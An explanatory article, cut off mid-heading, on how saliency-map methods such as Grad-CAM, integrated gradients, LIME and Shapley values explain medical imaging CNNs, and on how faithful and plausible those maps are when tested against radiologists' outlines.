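# Saliency-map explanations of neural networks in medical imaging: criticisms, formal definitions and tests

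## Why do medical imaging networks come with heat maps?

A saliency map, or heat map, scores each pixel or region of an image by its importance to a neural network's output. Medical imaging software usually lays the map over the scan in colour, so a radiologist who opens a chest X-ray with the label "pneumonia" also sees a red patch over part of one lung. Researchers compute most of these maps for convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which have long been widely used to classify images. They compute the maps after training, for networks that were not designed to be understood by people. Critics object that some of the maps fail basic tests and that the field has no agreed definition of a correct map.

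### One X-ray, from pixels to a probability

A computer stores a chest X-ray as a grid of brightness values. Software often shrinks the image to 224 by 224 pixels, which gives the network 50,176 values. The network's first layer consists of filters, each a small grid of weights, say three by three. The network places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each of the nine brightness values by the weight on top of it and adds up the products. Then it shifts the filter by a pixel and repeats.

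Suppose a filter has −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. On a patch of even brightness, the sum is 0. On a patch with brightness 10 down the left and 200 down the right, the sum is 3 × 200 − 3 × 10 = 570. This filter responds to vertical edges that go from dark to bright, such as one side of a rib. The sums, arranged in the same layout as their patches, form a feature map.

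The second layer applies its own filters to the feature maps of the first, and so on, often through dozens of layers. The network typically also replaces negative values with zero and lowers the resolution of the grid, so that each number in the last feature maps depends on a large part of the chest image. In *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review of explanation methods in medical imaging, Fayaz, Hagsong and colleagues (2026) distinguish pixels, the individual points of an image, from the features that intermediate layers compute from groups of pixels, such as edges, textures and anatomical structures.

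In a common design, the network then averages each of the last feature maps, multiplies each average by a weight for the class "pneumonia", and adds up the results. The total is the class score $s$. A fixed formula, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, turns the score into a probability, so a score of 0 gives 50% and a score of 1.5 gives 82%. An algorithm set the weights during training by comparing the network's probabilities with the labels on a large set of X-rays and adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that reduced the error.

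Anyone who has the weights can retrace this arithmetic, but it doesn't read as a reason for the diagnosis. A radiologist might justify the diagnosis by pointing to a dense opacity in the right lower lobe, whereas the network's calculation consists of millions of products, none of them labelled. Singh, Sengupta and Lakshminarayanan (2020), in *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis*, contrast deep networks with linear regression and decision trees, where a person can inspect the decision rule. In a deep network, they write, "the weights of the neurons can't be understood as knowledge directly". They also cite evidence that neither the strength nor the selectivity of a neuron's response, nor its effect on the network's decisions, is enough to establish how important that neuron is to a task.

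A heat map replaces those millions of numbers with one number per location. Many methods give positive numbers to pixels that raised the class score and negative numbers to pixels that lowered it, and software often colors them red and blue. The map is much easier to read, but, as Fayaz and colleagues point out, it does not show which property of the region mattered, such as its texture or shape. A red patch over the lower lung is equally consistent with a network that responded to an opacity, to the edge of the diaphragm, or to a wire lying on the patient's chest.

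### What people want the maps for

Researchers have claimed at least five uses for the same coloured overlay, and each of them raises a different question.

The most obvious reason to provide a heat map is to help check a single diagnosis. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a guide for radiologists, Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations help clinicians judge whether a model's behaviour fits medical knowledge before they act on its output. To make that judgement, the clinician needs to know whether the model's probability for this patient depended on the region the heat map shows in red.

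A map can also help locate the lesion. Many training sets record only whether a disease is present, so a network trained on them outputs no location, and the map is used to supply one. An expert's outline of the disease can show whether the red patch is in the right place. For this use, it hardly matters how the network reached its answer.

Heat maps can also help catch networks that rely on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. Durak and colleagues give the example of networks for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, that rely on the chest drains doctors insert to treat it. A map has to highlight the drain to expose such a network, so for this purpose it is most useful when it differs from what an expert would mark.

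Another reason given for heat maps is that they build trust. Singh and colleagues write that "showing what a model looked at while making the decision can inculcate trust". *Deep learning-based multiclass classification for the diagnosis of hand arthritis*, an X-ray study, credits explanation methods with "strengthening clinician confidence and facilitating regulatory acceptance". Analyzing the network cannot show whether confidence rises, because that requires studying people. Greater confidence is also helpful only when the network's output is correct, and Durak and colleagues warn that explanations sometimes reinforce misplaced trust.

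The most ambitious use of heat maps is to discover new signs. Fayaz and colleagues list the detection of "hidden patterns in data" among the benefits of explanation and describe a study that used saliency maps to identify the brain regions a CNN used to classify people by sex. When a sign is new, there is no expert outline to compare the map with. The researcher has to find out whether the region differs between the groups of patients, because the network's use of the region doesn't prove that it does.

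Studies often leave the intended use vague. In *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 371 studies and found that the early ones tended to state goals such as "to improve interpretability", without specifying a clinical application or user. Later studies more often name a specific goal, such as agreement with BI-RADS, the standard scheme for reporting breast images.

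### "Explainability" and "interpretability"

Singh and colleagues noted in 2020 that researchers often use the two words interchangeably. Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, still found that "no universally accepted distinction exists between them". Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, makes the same complaint about explainable AI research in general.

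Authors who do distinguish interpretation from explanation disagree on the difference. Singh and colleagues repeat a definition of interpretation as "mapping an abstract concept like the output class into a domain example", which would cover a picture of what the network treats as a typical pneumonia. Fayaz and colleagues define interpretation as something the reader does, "the human-centered process of understanding, analyzing, and assigning meaning to the explanations". Fotopoulos and colleagues use "interpretability" in two ways. In their introduction, they describe explanation methods as making AI decisions understandable, "a quality known as interpretability", but they later restrict the term to models that a person can understand without any additional explanatory mechanism, which rules out a CNN with a heat map.

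A post hoc explanation is a separate calculation run on a finished network. The alternative is a model whose workings people can follow. In a linear model with a handful of clinical measurements, the coefficients are the explanation. Some CNNs for lung nodules output the nodule's shape or margin as an intermediate step in predicting malignancy, and a doctor can check those findings against the scan. Of the 371 cancer imaging studies that Fotopoulos and colleagues reviewed, 305 used only post hoc methods, 21 used models that were interpretable by design, and 45 combined the two.

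Medical imaging networks come with heat maps largely because heat maps are convenient to add. According to Singh and colleagues, a researcher can train whatever network performs best and then apply a ready-made attribution method, which divides the prediction into a contribution for each pixel. But the explanation is then separate from the network and can be wrong about it.

### Plausible maps and faithful maps

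Plausibility is how well a map agrees with what a human expert would mark, and faithfulness is how well it reflects what the network's output depends on. Durak and colleagues stress that a map can have either property without the other. If a pneumothorax network relies on the chest drain, a map that highlights the drain is faithful but implausible, while one that highlights the collapsed lung is plausible but unfaithful. They consider the plausible, unfaithful map more worrying because nobody can tell it from a good one by looking at it.

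In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, heat map intensity correlated with hand-marked diagnostic features at between 0.66 and 0.89. In 74.7% of cases, the regions that experts identified aligned strongly with those in the map, and in 86.7% of the expert evaluations, the expert reported more trust after seeing the explanation. These results are good by the standards of the field, but the paper concludes that such agreement cannot establish faithfulness, and it recommends treating the map as "an indicator of plausibility and a clinical communication aid".

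### Three scores

Three measures recur in tests of heat maps.

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose an expert outlines a lesion of 100 pixels, the map highlights 80 pixels, and 60 of those lie inside the outline. Together the regions cover 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 pixels, so the IoU is 60/120 = 0.5. A heat map gives each pixel a value, so someone first has to choose a threshold above which a pixel counts as highlighted, and the IoU depends on that choice.

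The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) does not depend on choosing a single threshold. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that are diseased, and recall is the share of diseased pixels that the map highlights. For example, an image might have ten pixels, two of them diseased, with the diseased pixels ranked first and fourth by their value in the map. A threshold that includes only the top pixel gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2. Lowering the threshold to include the top four pixels captures both diseased ones, so precision falls to 1/2 and recall rises to 1. A standard way to calculate the area is to average the precision at those two points, which gives 0.75.

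This score suits small lesions. If a lesion fills 100 pixels out of 10,000 and a map highlights all of it plus 400 healthy pixels, the map has wrongly marked only about 4% of the healthy tissue, but its precision is just 20% because only 100 of the 500 highlighted pixels belong to the lesion.

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares two images with each other, and equals 1 when they are identical. Leaving out small constants that prevent division by zero, the formula for images $A$ and $B$ is

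$$\frac{2m_Am_B}{m_A^2+m_B^2}\times\frac{2c}{v_A+v_B}$$

where $m$ is an image's mean brightness, $v$ its variance, and $c$ the covariance of the two. Let one map have the pixel values 1, 2, 3, 4 and another 1, 2, 4, 3. Both means are 2.5, both variances are 1.25 and the covariance is 1, so the SSIM is 1 × 2/2.5 = 0.8. On real images, software calculates this in small windows and averages the results. Researchers use SSIM to see how much a map changes when they alter something, such as the network's weights.

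IoU and AUPRC measure plausibility when the reference is an expert's outline. SSIM uses no expert judgment or information about disease. To test faithfulness more directly, a researcher has to intervene, for example by masking the highlighted pixels, rerunning the network and recording how far the predicted probability falls.

### How common the maps are, and how rarely anyone tests them

Many medical imaging studies don't explain their networks' outputs, and the share that do varies a great deal by specialty, but those that explain an image classifier mostly use a heat map. In *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026), 63 of 78 studies included some explanation, and 48 used class activation mapping, a family of methods that build a coarse map from a late layer of the CNN. Grad-CAM, the best-known of these methods, was the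 most common in *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, but only 47 of the 127 studies there offered any explanation. In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, only 18.8% did.

Al-Hammad and colleagues reviewed 61 dental imaging studies, all of which had to include an explanation or interpretability component. Of these, 56 made some broad check that the highlighted anatomy looked right, usually by eye, and six formally compared the maps with marked regions. In a separate count, the reviewers classed the evaluation in eight studies as quantitative. None of the 61 ran what the reviewers would accept as a faithfulness test. One study measured clinicians' trust.

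Fayaz and colleagues report that 10 of the 124 studies they reviewed (8%) used "human-centered validation", but other parts of their paper conflict with this figure. Elsewhere they describe the ten as studies with formal quantitative evaluation, and only two of the ten listed in their table involve users. In their limitations section, they say that none of the reviewed studies explicitly used formal metrics for explainability. The safest reading is that about ten studies evaluated their explanations in some way.

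Other reviews find more human involvement. Fotopoulos and colleagues found that 104 of 371 cancer imaging studies (28%) relied mainly on experts or users to validate the explanation. Another 74 mixed methods, most often combining expert feedback with quantitative measures. Only ten relied on quantitative metrics, and the reviewers note that these mostly scored the network's predictions, not its explanations. The remaining studies included 178 (48%) that reported no validation.

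Fetal ultrasound looks better, with 22 of the 78 studies reporting a quantitative test of faithfulness. But the true number may be lower, because one of the most common metrics counted, the pointing game, tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. It checks whether the map's brightest point falls inside a region that an expert has marked.

Machine learning researchers at large evaluate explanations differently from the researchers covered in the dental and cancer reviews. In a survey in *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, 56% of papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness and 11% included user studies. In the dental and cancer reviews, researchers were much more likely to ask an expert whether the map looked right than to test whether the network depended on the areas it highlighted.

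## How are the heat maps computed, and what do their numbers mean?

Heat map methods can produce very different pictures from the same X-ray and the same network, because their numbers measure different things. A toy network with four inputs makes this easy to check by hand. Suppose an image has regions A, B, C and D, and the network outputs 1 ("disease") if A and B are both visible or if C is visible, and 0 otherwise. A and B could be two faint signs that count only in combination, C a sign that is enough by itself, and D a blank corner of the film. If $a$ is 1 when region A is visible and 0 when it is masked, and likewise for the others, the output is

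$$F = ab + c - abc$$

The last term keeps the output at 1 when A, B and C are all visible. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes real images the same way, with a 1 or a 0 for each pixel.

When the whole image is visible, $F = 1$. The methods below give four different answers to how much each region mattered.

### The gradient and SmoothGrad

The simplest map shows the gradient, which is the rate at which the class score changes when one pixel changes and the others stay fixed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A CNN isn't linear. But for images very close to the one at hand, a linear function approximates its score $S$, and the weights of that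 function are the gradient. Their map gives pixel $i$ the value

$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

For a colour image, the heat map shows the largest of the red, green and blue values at each pixel. Backpropagation computes all the derivatives in a single backward pass through the network. Training uses the same procedure to work out how to adjust the weights.

The gradient measures how strongly a slight change in a pixel would change the score, not how much the pixel contributed to it. If $S = 3x_1 + x_2$, with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 5$, the whole score of 5 comes from the second pixel, but the gradient map makes the first pixel three times as bright as the second. Taking the absolute value also hides whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score, as Singh and colleagues point out.

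For the toy network, the derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial a} = b(1-c), \quad \frac{\partial F}{\partial b} = a(1-c), \quad \frac{\partial F}{\partial c} = 1-ab, \quad \frac{\partial F}{\partial d} = 0$$

At the full image, where $a = b = c = 1$, all four are 0, so the map is blank even though the network outputs "disease". Researchers call this saturation, meaning the output has levelled off and small changes no longer affect it.

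Gradient maps of real networks are usually speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved in small steps from one image to another that looked identical to it, and found that the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated sharply on the way. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image, compute the gradient, repeat this $n$ times and average the results:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_k)$$

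Here $\varepsilon_k$ is the $k$-th sample of noise. A noise level of 10% to 20% of the image's brightness range seemed to work best, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. Smilkov and colleagues judged this by eye because they had no correct map to compare with.

SmoothGrad therefore measures average sensitivity over a neighbourhood of noisy images. Sarpong and Commey's survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), shows that the average of the signed gradients is exactly the gradient of a smoothed network, whose output is the original network's average output over noisy copies of the image. This fails if the software takes absolute values before averaging. In the toy network, the signed average is still 0 for every region because independent noise with a mean of zero cancels out.

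Display settings also affect how a map looks. A few pixels often have far larger gradients than the rest, and Smilkov and colleagues warn that the map can look almost entirely black unless the software caps these values. They cap them at the 99th percentile.

### Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. In ordinary backpropagation, the gradient passes back through a ReLU only if the unit's input was positive on the forward pass. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which also requires the gradient arriving from the layer above to be positive. If a gradient of −2 reaches a ReLU whose input was positive, ordinary backpropagation passes on −2 and guided backpropagation passes on 0.

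Guided backpropagation produces sharp images, but it's hard to say what their numbers measure. Suppose a pixel with a positive value $x$ feeds two ReLUs, and the score is the first unit's output minus the second's. The score is $x - x = 0$ for any positive $x$, and the true gradient is $1 - 1 = 0$. Guided backpropagation discards the −1 and gives the pixel an importance of 1. Springenberg and colleagues note that the method does not compute a true gradient. Roughly, it traces the paths through which a pixel raises the score and ignores those through which the same pixel lowers it.

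Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) splits up the score itself. It assigns the whole score to the output unit as "relevance" and passes that relevance back one layer at a time, giving each unit a share in proportion to what it fed forward. If unit $i$ has value $x_i$ and its connection to unit $j$ has weight $w_{ij}$, then

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{k} x_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

If two units contributed 6 and 4 to a unit whose relevance is 5, they receive 3 and 2. If they had contributed 6 and −5.9, the denominator would be 0.1 and they would receive 300 and −295. Practical versions add a small constant $\epsilon$ to the denominator to limit such large values. Other versions give more weight to positive contributions, and researchers often apply different rules at different depths. DeepLIFT, a related method, splits up the difference between the network's activity on this image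 and on a reference image.

An LRP number is a pixel's share of the score under a particular splitting rule. Sarpong and Commey cite a result that for ReLU networks without constant terms, LRP with the $\epsilon$-rule gives each pixel its value multiplied by its gradient. In a linear model, that product is exactly what the pixel contributed to the score. Smilkov and colleagues observe that the product is 0 for any pixel with value 0, so if the software codes black as 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

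### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deal with saturation by measuring the gradient all the way from a baseline image $x'$ to the actual image $x$. The baseline stands for an absence of information, and for photographs they suggest a black image. The method fades the image in from the baseline, adds up each pixel's gradient along the way, and multiplies the result by the pixel's total change:

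$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

In practice, 20 to 300 steps along the path approximate the integral.

They illustrate this with a network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its single input goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that. At an input of 2, the gradient is 0. But along the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the integrated gradient is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole change in the output.

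The toy network works out the same way. With an all-masked baseline, all four variables equal $t$ at each point on the path. The derivative for A is then $t(1-t)$, and

$$\int_0^1 (t - t^2)\,dt = \frac12 - \frac13 = \frac16$$

B gets the same. The derivative for C is $1 - t^2$, which integrates to $1 - \frac13 = \frac23$, and D gets 0. The four numbers add up to 1, which is the output on the full image minus the output on the baseline.

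Each number is a pixel's share of that difference, so it depends on the baseline. A pixel that matches the baseline gets 0. Air looks dark on an X-ray, so with a black baseline the method tends to assign low values to the air-filled gap of a pneumothorax, however much the network relied on it. XRAI, a variant, divides the image into segments and ranks them by their average integrated gradient, which produces solid patches instead of scattered dots.

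### Hiding parts of the image

The remaining general methods need no gradients. They mask parts of the image, rerun the network and measure how the output changes, so they also work on commercial software whose weights are secret. The choice of what replaces the masked pixels affects the heat map.

Occlusion is the most direct of them. It covers one patch at a time, often with grey, and records the fall in the output:

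$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ with patch } p \text{ covered})$$

According to *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016), the original version, by Zeiler and Fergus, plotted the probability of the correct class for each position of the patch, so low values marked the important places. Singh and colleagues report that covering single pixels can take hours per image, and researchers commonly use patches of 5 by 5 pixels or more. On a 224 by 224 image, 5-by-5 patches cut the number of runs from 50,176 to about 2,000.

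An occlusion score measures how much the network's output would change if one patch alone were missing. In the toy network, C still triggers the diagnosis if A or B is hidden, and A and B still trigger it if C is hidden, so occlusion gives all four regions a score of 0.

LIME hides many parts at once. The software first divides the image into superpixels, which are clusters of neighbouring pixels of similar colour or texture. It then makes many copies of the image with random superpixels masked, runs the network on each, and fits a linear model $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$ to the outputs, where $z_i$ is 1 if superpixel $i$ is visible. The fit minimises

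$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2$$

plus a penalty that keeps the model simple. The weight $\pi(z)$ is larger for copies that resemble the original, and the coefficients $\phi_i$ become the heat map.

With four regions there are only 16 possible masks. If all masks have equal weight and there is no penalty, each coefficient is the average output with the region visible minus the average with it hidden. For A, that is 6/8 − 4/8 = 1/4, and B gets the same. For C it is 8/8 − 2/8 = 3/4, and for D it is 0. The coefficients add up to 5/4 and $\phi_0$ is 0, so the linear model predicts 1.25 for the full image, where the network outputs 1. A LIME number is a slope in a simplified model of the network, and that model may not match the network closely. The coefficients also depend on the weights. If the weights were concentrated on the full image and the four copies with one region hidden,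 every coefficient would be 0, as with occlusion. Chockler and colleagues add that LIME never refines its initial division into superpixels, so a crude division brings irrelevant pixels into the explanation.

RISE also uses random masks, but it doesn't fit a linear model. It scores a pixel by the network's average output over the masked copies in which that pixel is visible. With each region visible half the time, A and B get 3/4 and C gets 1. D has no effect on the output, so its score is the network's average output over all the masks, which is 5/8 rather than 0. A RISE score therefore means something only relative to the other scores on the same map.

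### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Imagine revealing the regions one by one in a random order and crediting each region with the change in output at the moment it appears. The Shapley value is a region's average credit over all possible orders. For $d$ regions, with $v(S)$ the output when only the regions in the set $S$ are visible,

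$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the regions in $S$ have appeared before region $i$.

D never changes the toy network's output, so only the six orders of A, B and C matter. In the order A, B, C, the output switches to 1 when B appears. In the order B, A, C, it switches when A appears. In the other four, C appears before A and B are both present, so the output switches when C appears. The scores are therefore 1/6 for A, 1/6 for B, 4/6 for C and 0 for D.

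Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the network's output for every subset of regions. Twenty regions have about a million subsets, so nobody computes exact values for the pixels of an X-ray. KernelSHAP, a common approximation, uses LIME's regression with particular weights and requires the linear model to match the network's output exactly for the full image and the fully masked one. With four regions, the weights are 1/4 for masks that show one or three regions and 1/8 for masks that show two. The regression returns the exact Shapley values if it uses every mask. In practice, the software estimates them from a sample of masks.

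### Why the answers differ

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the full image | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion, one region at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0 |
| LIME, equal weights | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| RISE, half of regions visible | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 | 5/8 |

There is no arithmetic error in the table. Occlusion gives C a score of 0 because the diagnosis would survive the loss of C. Shapley values give it 2/3 because C is usually the region that triggers the diagnosis when the image is revealed piece by piece. Both statements are true of the same network. (Chockler and colleagues would look for a smallest set of pixels that is enough for the diagnosis, and here both C alone and A with B would qualify.)

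The same thing could easily happen in a clinic. If a patient has pneumonia in both lungs and either opacity alone would be enough for the network, covering one of them barely changes the output. An occlusion map might then be nearly blank over both opacities. A radiologist who read it as a map of what the network had used would wrongly conclude that it had used neither.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree in this example because no variable in $F$ is raised to a power higher than one. They can differ on other functions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). On the straight path between these points, the first input is always the smaller, so integrated gradients give it all the credit. Shapley values credit whichever input is switched on second and average over the two orders,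 so each input receives 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

Sarpong and Commey state the general principle that two maps of the same prediction are comparable only if they share a baseline, a way of masking and other such choices. They write that "disagreement under different choices reflects the choices, not the model." They cite a study of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The principle explains why careful researchers get different maps, but it is little help to a clinician, who usually sees a coloured overlay without being told which baseline or mask produced it.

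### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on the network's late feature maps instead of its pixels. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced the method, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, breaks it down into three steps. The software computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map in a chosen layer, normally the last convolutional one. It averages the gradients over each map to get one weight per map. Then it adds up the maps, multiplied by their weights, and sets negative totals to zero:

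$$L = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

$A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map and $Z$ is its number of cells. If the maps are 7 by 7 and the image is 224 by 224, each cell corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels. The smooth blobs on the overlay come from enlarging that small grid. Software usually also rescales the values to run from 0 to 1, so the hottest spot is equally red whether the network gave the disease a probability of 5% or 95%.

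A Grad-CAM value is high where a feature is strong, if increasing that feature would raise the score on average across the whole image. Several variants change only how the features are weighted. Grad-CAM++ gives more weight to positive gradients, while Ablation-CAM weights each feature map by how much the score drops when that map is switched off. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the coarse map by a guided backpropagation map to add fine detail.

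### Where the averaging goes wrong

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified a fault in the averaging step. Take a network with a single 2 by 2 feature map, whose score is a weighted sum of the four cells:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0 & 4\end{pmatrix}$$

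The score is 0×4 + 0×0 + 0×0 + 4×1 = 4, and all of it comes from the lower right cell. The gradient of a weighted sum is its weights, which here average (0 + 0 + 0 + 4)/4 = 1. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole feature map by this average, which leaves it unchanged, so the heat map is brightest at the upper left even though that cell contributed nothing to the score.

HiResCAM, their alternative, multiplies the gradient and the feature map cell by cell before adding up the maps:

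$$W \odot A = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0 & 4\end{pmatrix}$$

If the map is supposed to show which cells produced the score, HiResCAM is correct here and Grad-CAM is wrong, whereas the differences in the table above have no right answer.

Draelos and Carin prove that this holds for any CNN in which a single fully connected layer (one that computes a weighted sum of all the cells) follows the last convolutional layer. This is because the score of such a network is the sum of the cell-by-cell products plus a constant. Grad-CAM also lacks the fault if the network averages each of the last feature maps before weighting them, as standard ResNets and DenseNets do. All the cells of a map then have the same weight, so averaging the gradients changes nothing, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical heat maps at that layer.

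The guarantee covers cells of the last feature map rather than pixels. Each cell depends on a large part of the image, so a bright cell over the lung may also depend on the edge of the heart. Draelos and Carin consider it acceptable to enlarge the map to the size of the image because typical CNNs preserve spatial relationships.

People may well prefer the less accurate map. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps for ordinary photographs, using a network for which the two methods give different maps. For most types of object, the workers judged the Grad-CAM maps larger, rounder and more focused on the object. The Grad-CAM maps also overlapped slightly better with the objects' outlines (an average IoU of 31.8%, against 29.1% for the other method).

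### Chest CT

Draelos and Carin (2021), in *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes*, compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on a network trained to detect 80 abnormalities, using a collection of 36,316 scans. The network scores each slice with a single fully connected layer and averages the scores, and they extended their proof to cover this design. In their examples of three lung findings (ground-glass change, opacity and aspiration), Grad-CAM highlighted the heart or the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. They suspect that the network has a feature for "light grey". These lung abnormalities are light grey, but the heart is more so, and Grad-CAM is brightest where the feature is strongest. For three other findings, including honeycombing of the lungs, both methods gave reasonable maps.

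Draelos and Carin also measured how much of the highlighted area lay in organs where the abnormality can occur. On an ordinarily trained network, the figure was 20.1% for Grad-CAM and 20.7% for HiResCAM. On a second network, it was 21.4% for Grad-CAM and 27.6% for HiResCAM, but they had trained that network with a penalty for HiResCAM maps that highlighted areas outside those organs, which gave HiResCAM an advantage. The wrong-organ examples also come from this second network. The organ scores therefore add little to the case for HiResCAM, which depends mainly on the proof.

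The proof does not extend to networks with several fully connected layers. Draelos and Carin state that neither method has a guarantee for such networks, and that in 2020 they knew of no gradient-based method that gave reliable, class-specific maps for every CNN. If the toy network had several fully connected layers, its score would not have to be a sum of one term per cell, and the later layers could compute something like "(A and B) or C". If they computed $F$ from four cells, the gradient at the full image would be 0, and so would every cell of the HiResCAM map. For sensitive applications, Draelos and Carin recommend choosing a network that ends in one fully connected layer, so developers have to consider explanations before training.

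## Do the highlighted regions match the disease?

A localisation test compares a heat map with a radiologist's outline of the disease. One score is the intersection over union (IoU). A threshold first turns the map into a shape, and the IoU is the area shared by the shape and the outline, divided by the total area they cover. The hit rate is more lenient because it uses only the map's brightest point. It is the share of images in which that point falls inside the outline, a check known as the pointing game. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing explanations, scores overlap with lesions in mammograms, but much of the detailed evidence comes from chest X-rays.

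### Seven methods and three radiologists

Saporta and colleagues (2022, *Nature Machine Intelligence*) tested saliency maps on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford. They trained networks on labels for whole images, without outlines of the findings, and tested them on 668 X-rays from 500 other patients. They checked whether the maps located ten findings: airspace opacity, atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material), edema, an enlarged cardiomediastinum, lung lesions, pleural effusion, pneumothorax, and support devices such as pacemakers and tubes.

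Two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience drew the outlines that served as ground truth. Three others drew outlines under the same instructions and also marked the single most representative point of each finding. Their agreement with the first two is the human benchmark. All five knew which findings were present. The outlines were released as CheXlocalize, which *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) uses to compare multimodal language models against the same Grad-CAM and radiologist hit rates.

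Saporta and colleagues ran Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and integrated gradients on three CNN architectures, DenseNet121, ResNet152 and Inception-v4. They ran DeepLIFT, LRP, occlusion and Eigen-CAM (which uses the dominant pattern in the feature maps) only on DenseNet121. They averaged the maps of many trained networks. A single network gave lower overlap for all ten findings, so software that runs just one would probably do worse than the published figures.

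Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 generally did best, but on average its IoU was 24.0% below the human benchmark and its hit rate 29.4% below. These gaps are relative, so an IoU of 0.38 against the radiologists' 0.50 would be a 24% gap. IoU was significantly lower than the benchmark for five of the ten findings, and hit rate for seven. Lung lesions had the largest gap, at 76.2% on IoU and 65.9% on hit rate.

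The network detected support devices with an AUROC of 0.969, meaning that a random X-ray with a device scored higher than a random one without a device about 97% of the time. Yet the heat map's IoU was 0.163 and its hit rate 0.355, while the benchmark radiologists' hit rate was above 0.9. So a network can be very good at detecting something even when its best available heat map usually peaks somewhere else.

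On atelectasis and consolidation, the map scored higher than the radiologists on IoU, by 128.1% for consolidation. Its hit rate was not significantly higher than theirs for any finding. Drawing habits may explain part of this. In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, Qiu (2026) found that the benchmark radiologists' outlines typically had only 68% of the area of the ground-truth outlines. An outline that small cannot have an IoU above 0.68, even if it lies entirely inside the larger one. Grad-CAM's shapes tend to be too large, which lowers IoU less when the ground-truth outline is also drawn large.

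### Small, thin and uncertain findings

Saporta and colleagues fitted separate regressions to see which findings the maps located badly. The predicted IoU was 0.57 higher for the largest example of a finding than for the smallest, 0.43 lower for the most elongated than for the least, and 0.26 lower for the least rectangular than for the most. These three effects can't be added together, because each regression considered one property alone and a finding can be both small and elongated. The number of separate patches of disease had no significant effect on IoU.

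The maps' low resolution may account for some of this. The Grad-CAM maps were 14 by 14 cells, enlarged to fit images usually about 2,000 pixels across. Each cell therefore covered about 143 by 143 pixels, which is far too coarse to follow a catheter.

The maps also matched the outlines better when the network was more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.285 between its probability and the IoU across all findings. Saporta and colleagues suggest that maps may be safer to use when the network makes a confident positive prediction, but the evidence for this is rather weak. For this correlation, they blanked the map whenever the probability fell below a cutoff, so any disease the network missed was automatically recorded as a low probability with an IoU of 0. When they looked at hits on X-rays that showed the disease, confidence and localisation were positively correlated for only four of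 the ten findings.

### Larger networks

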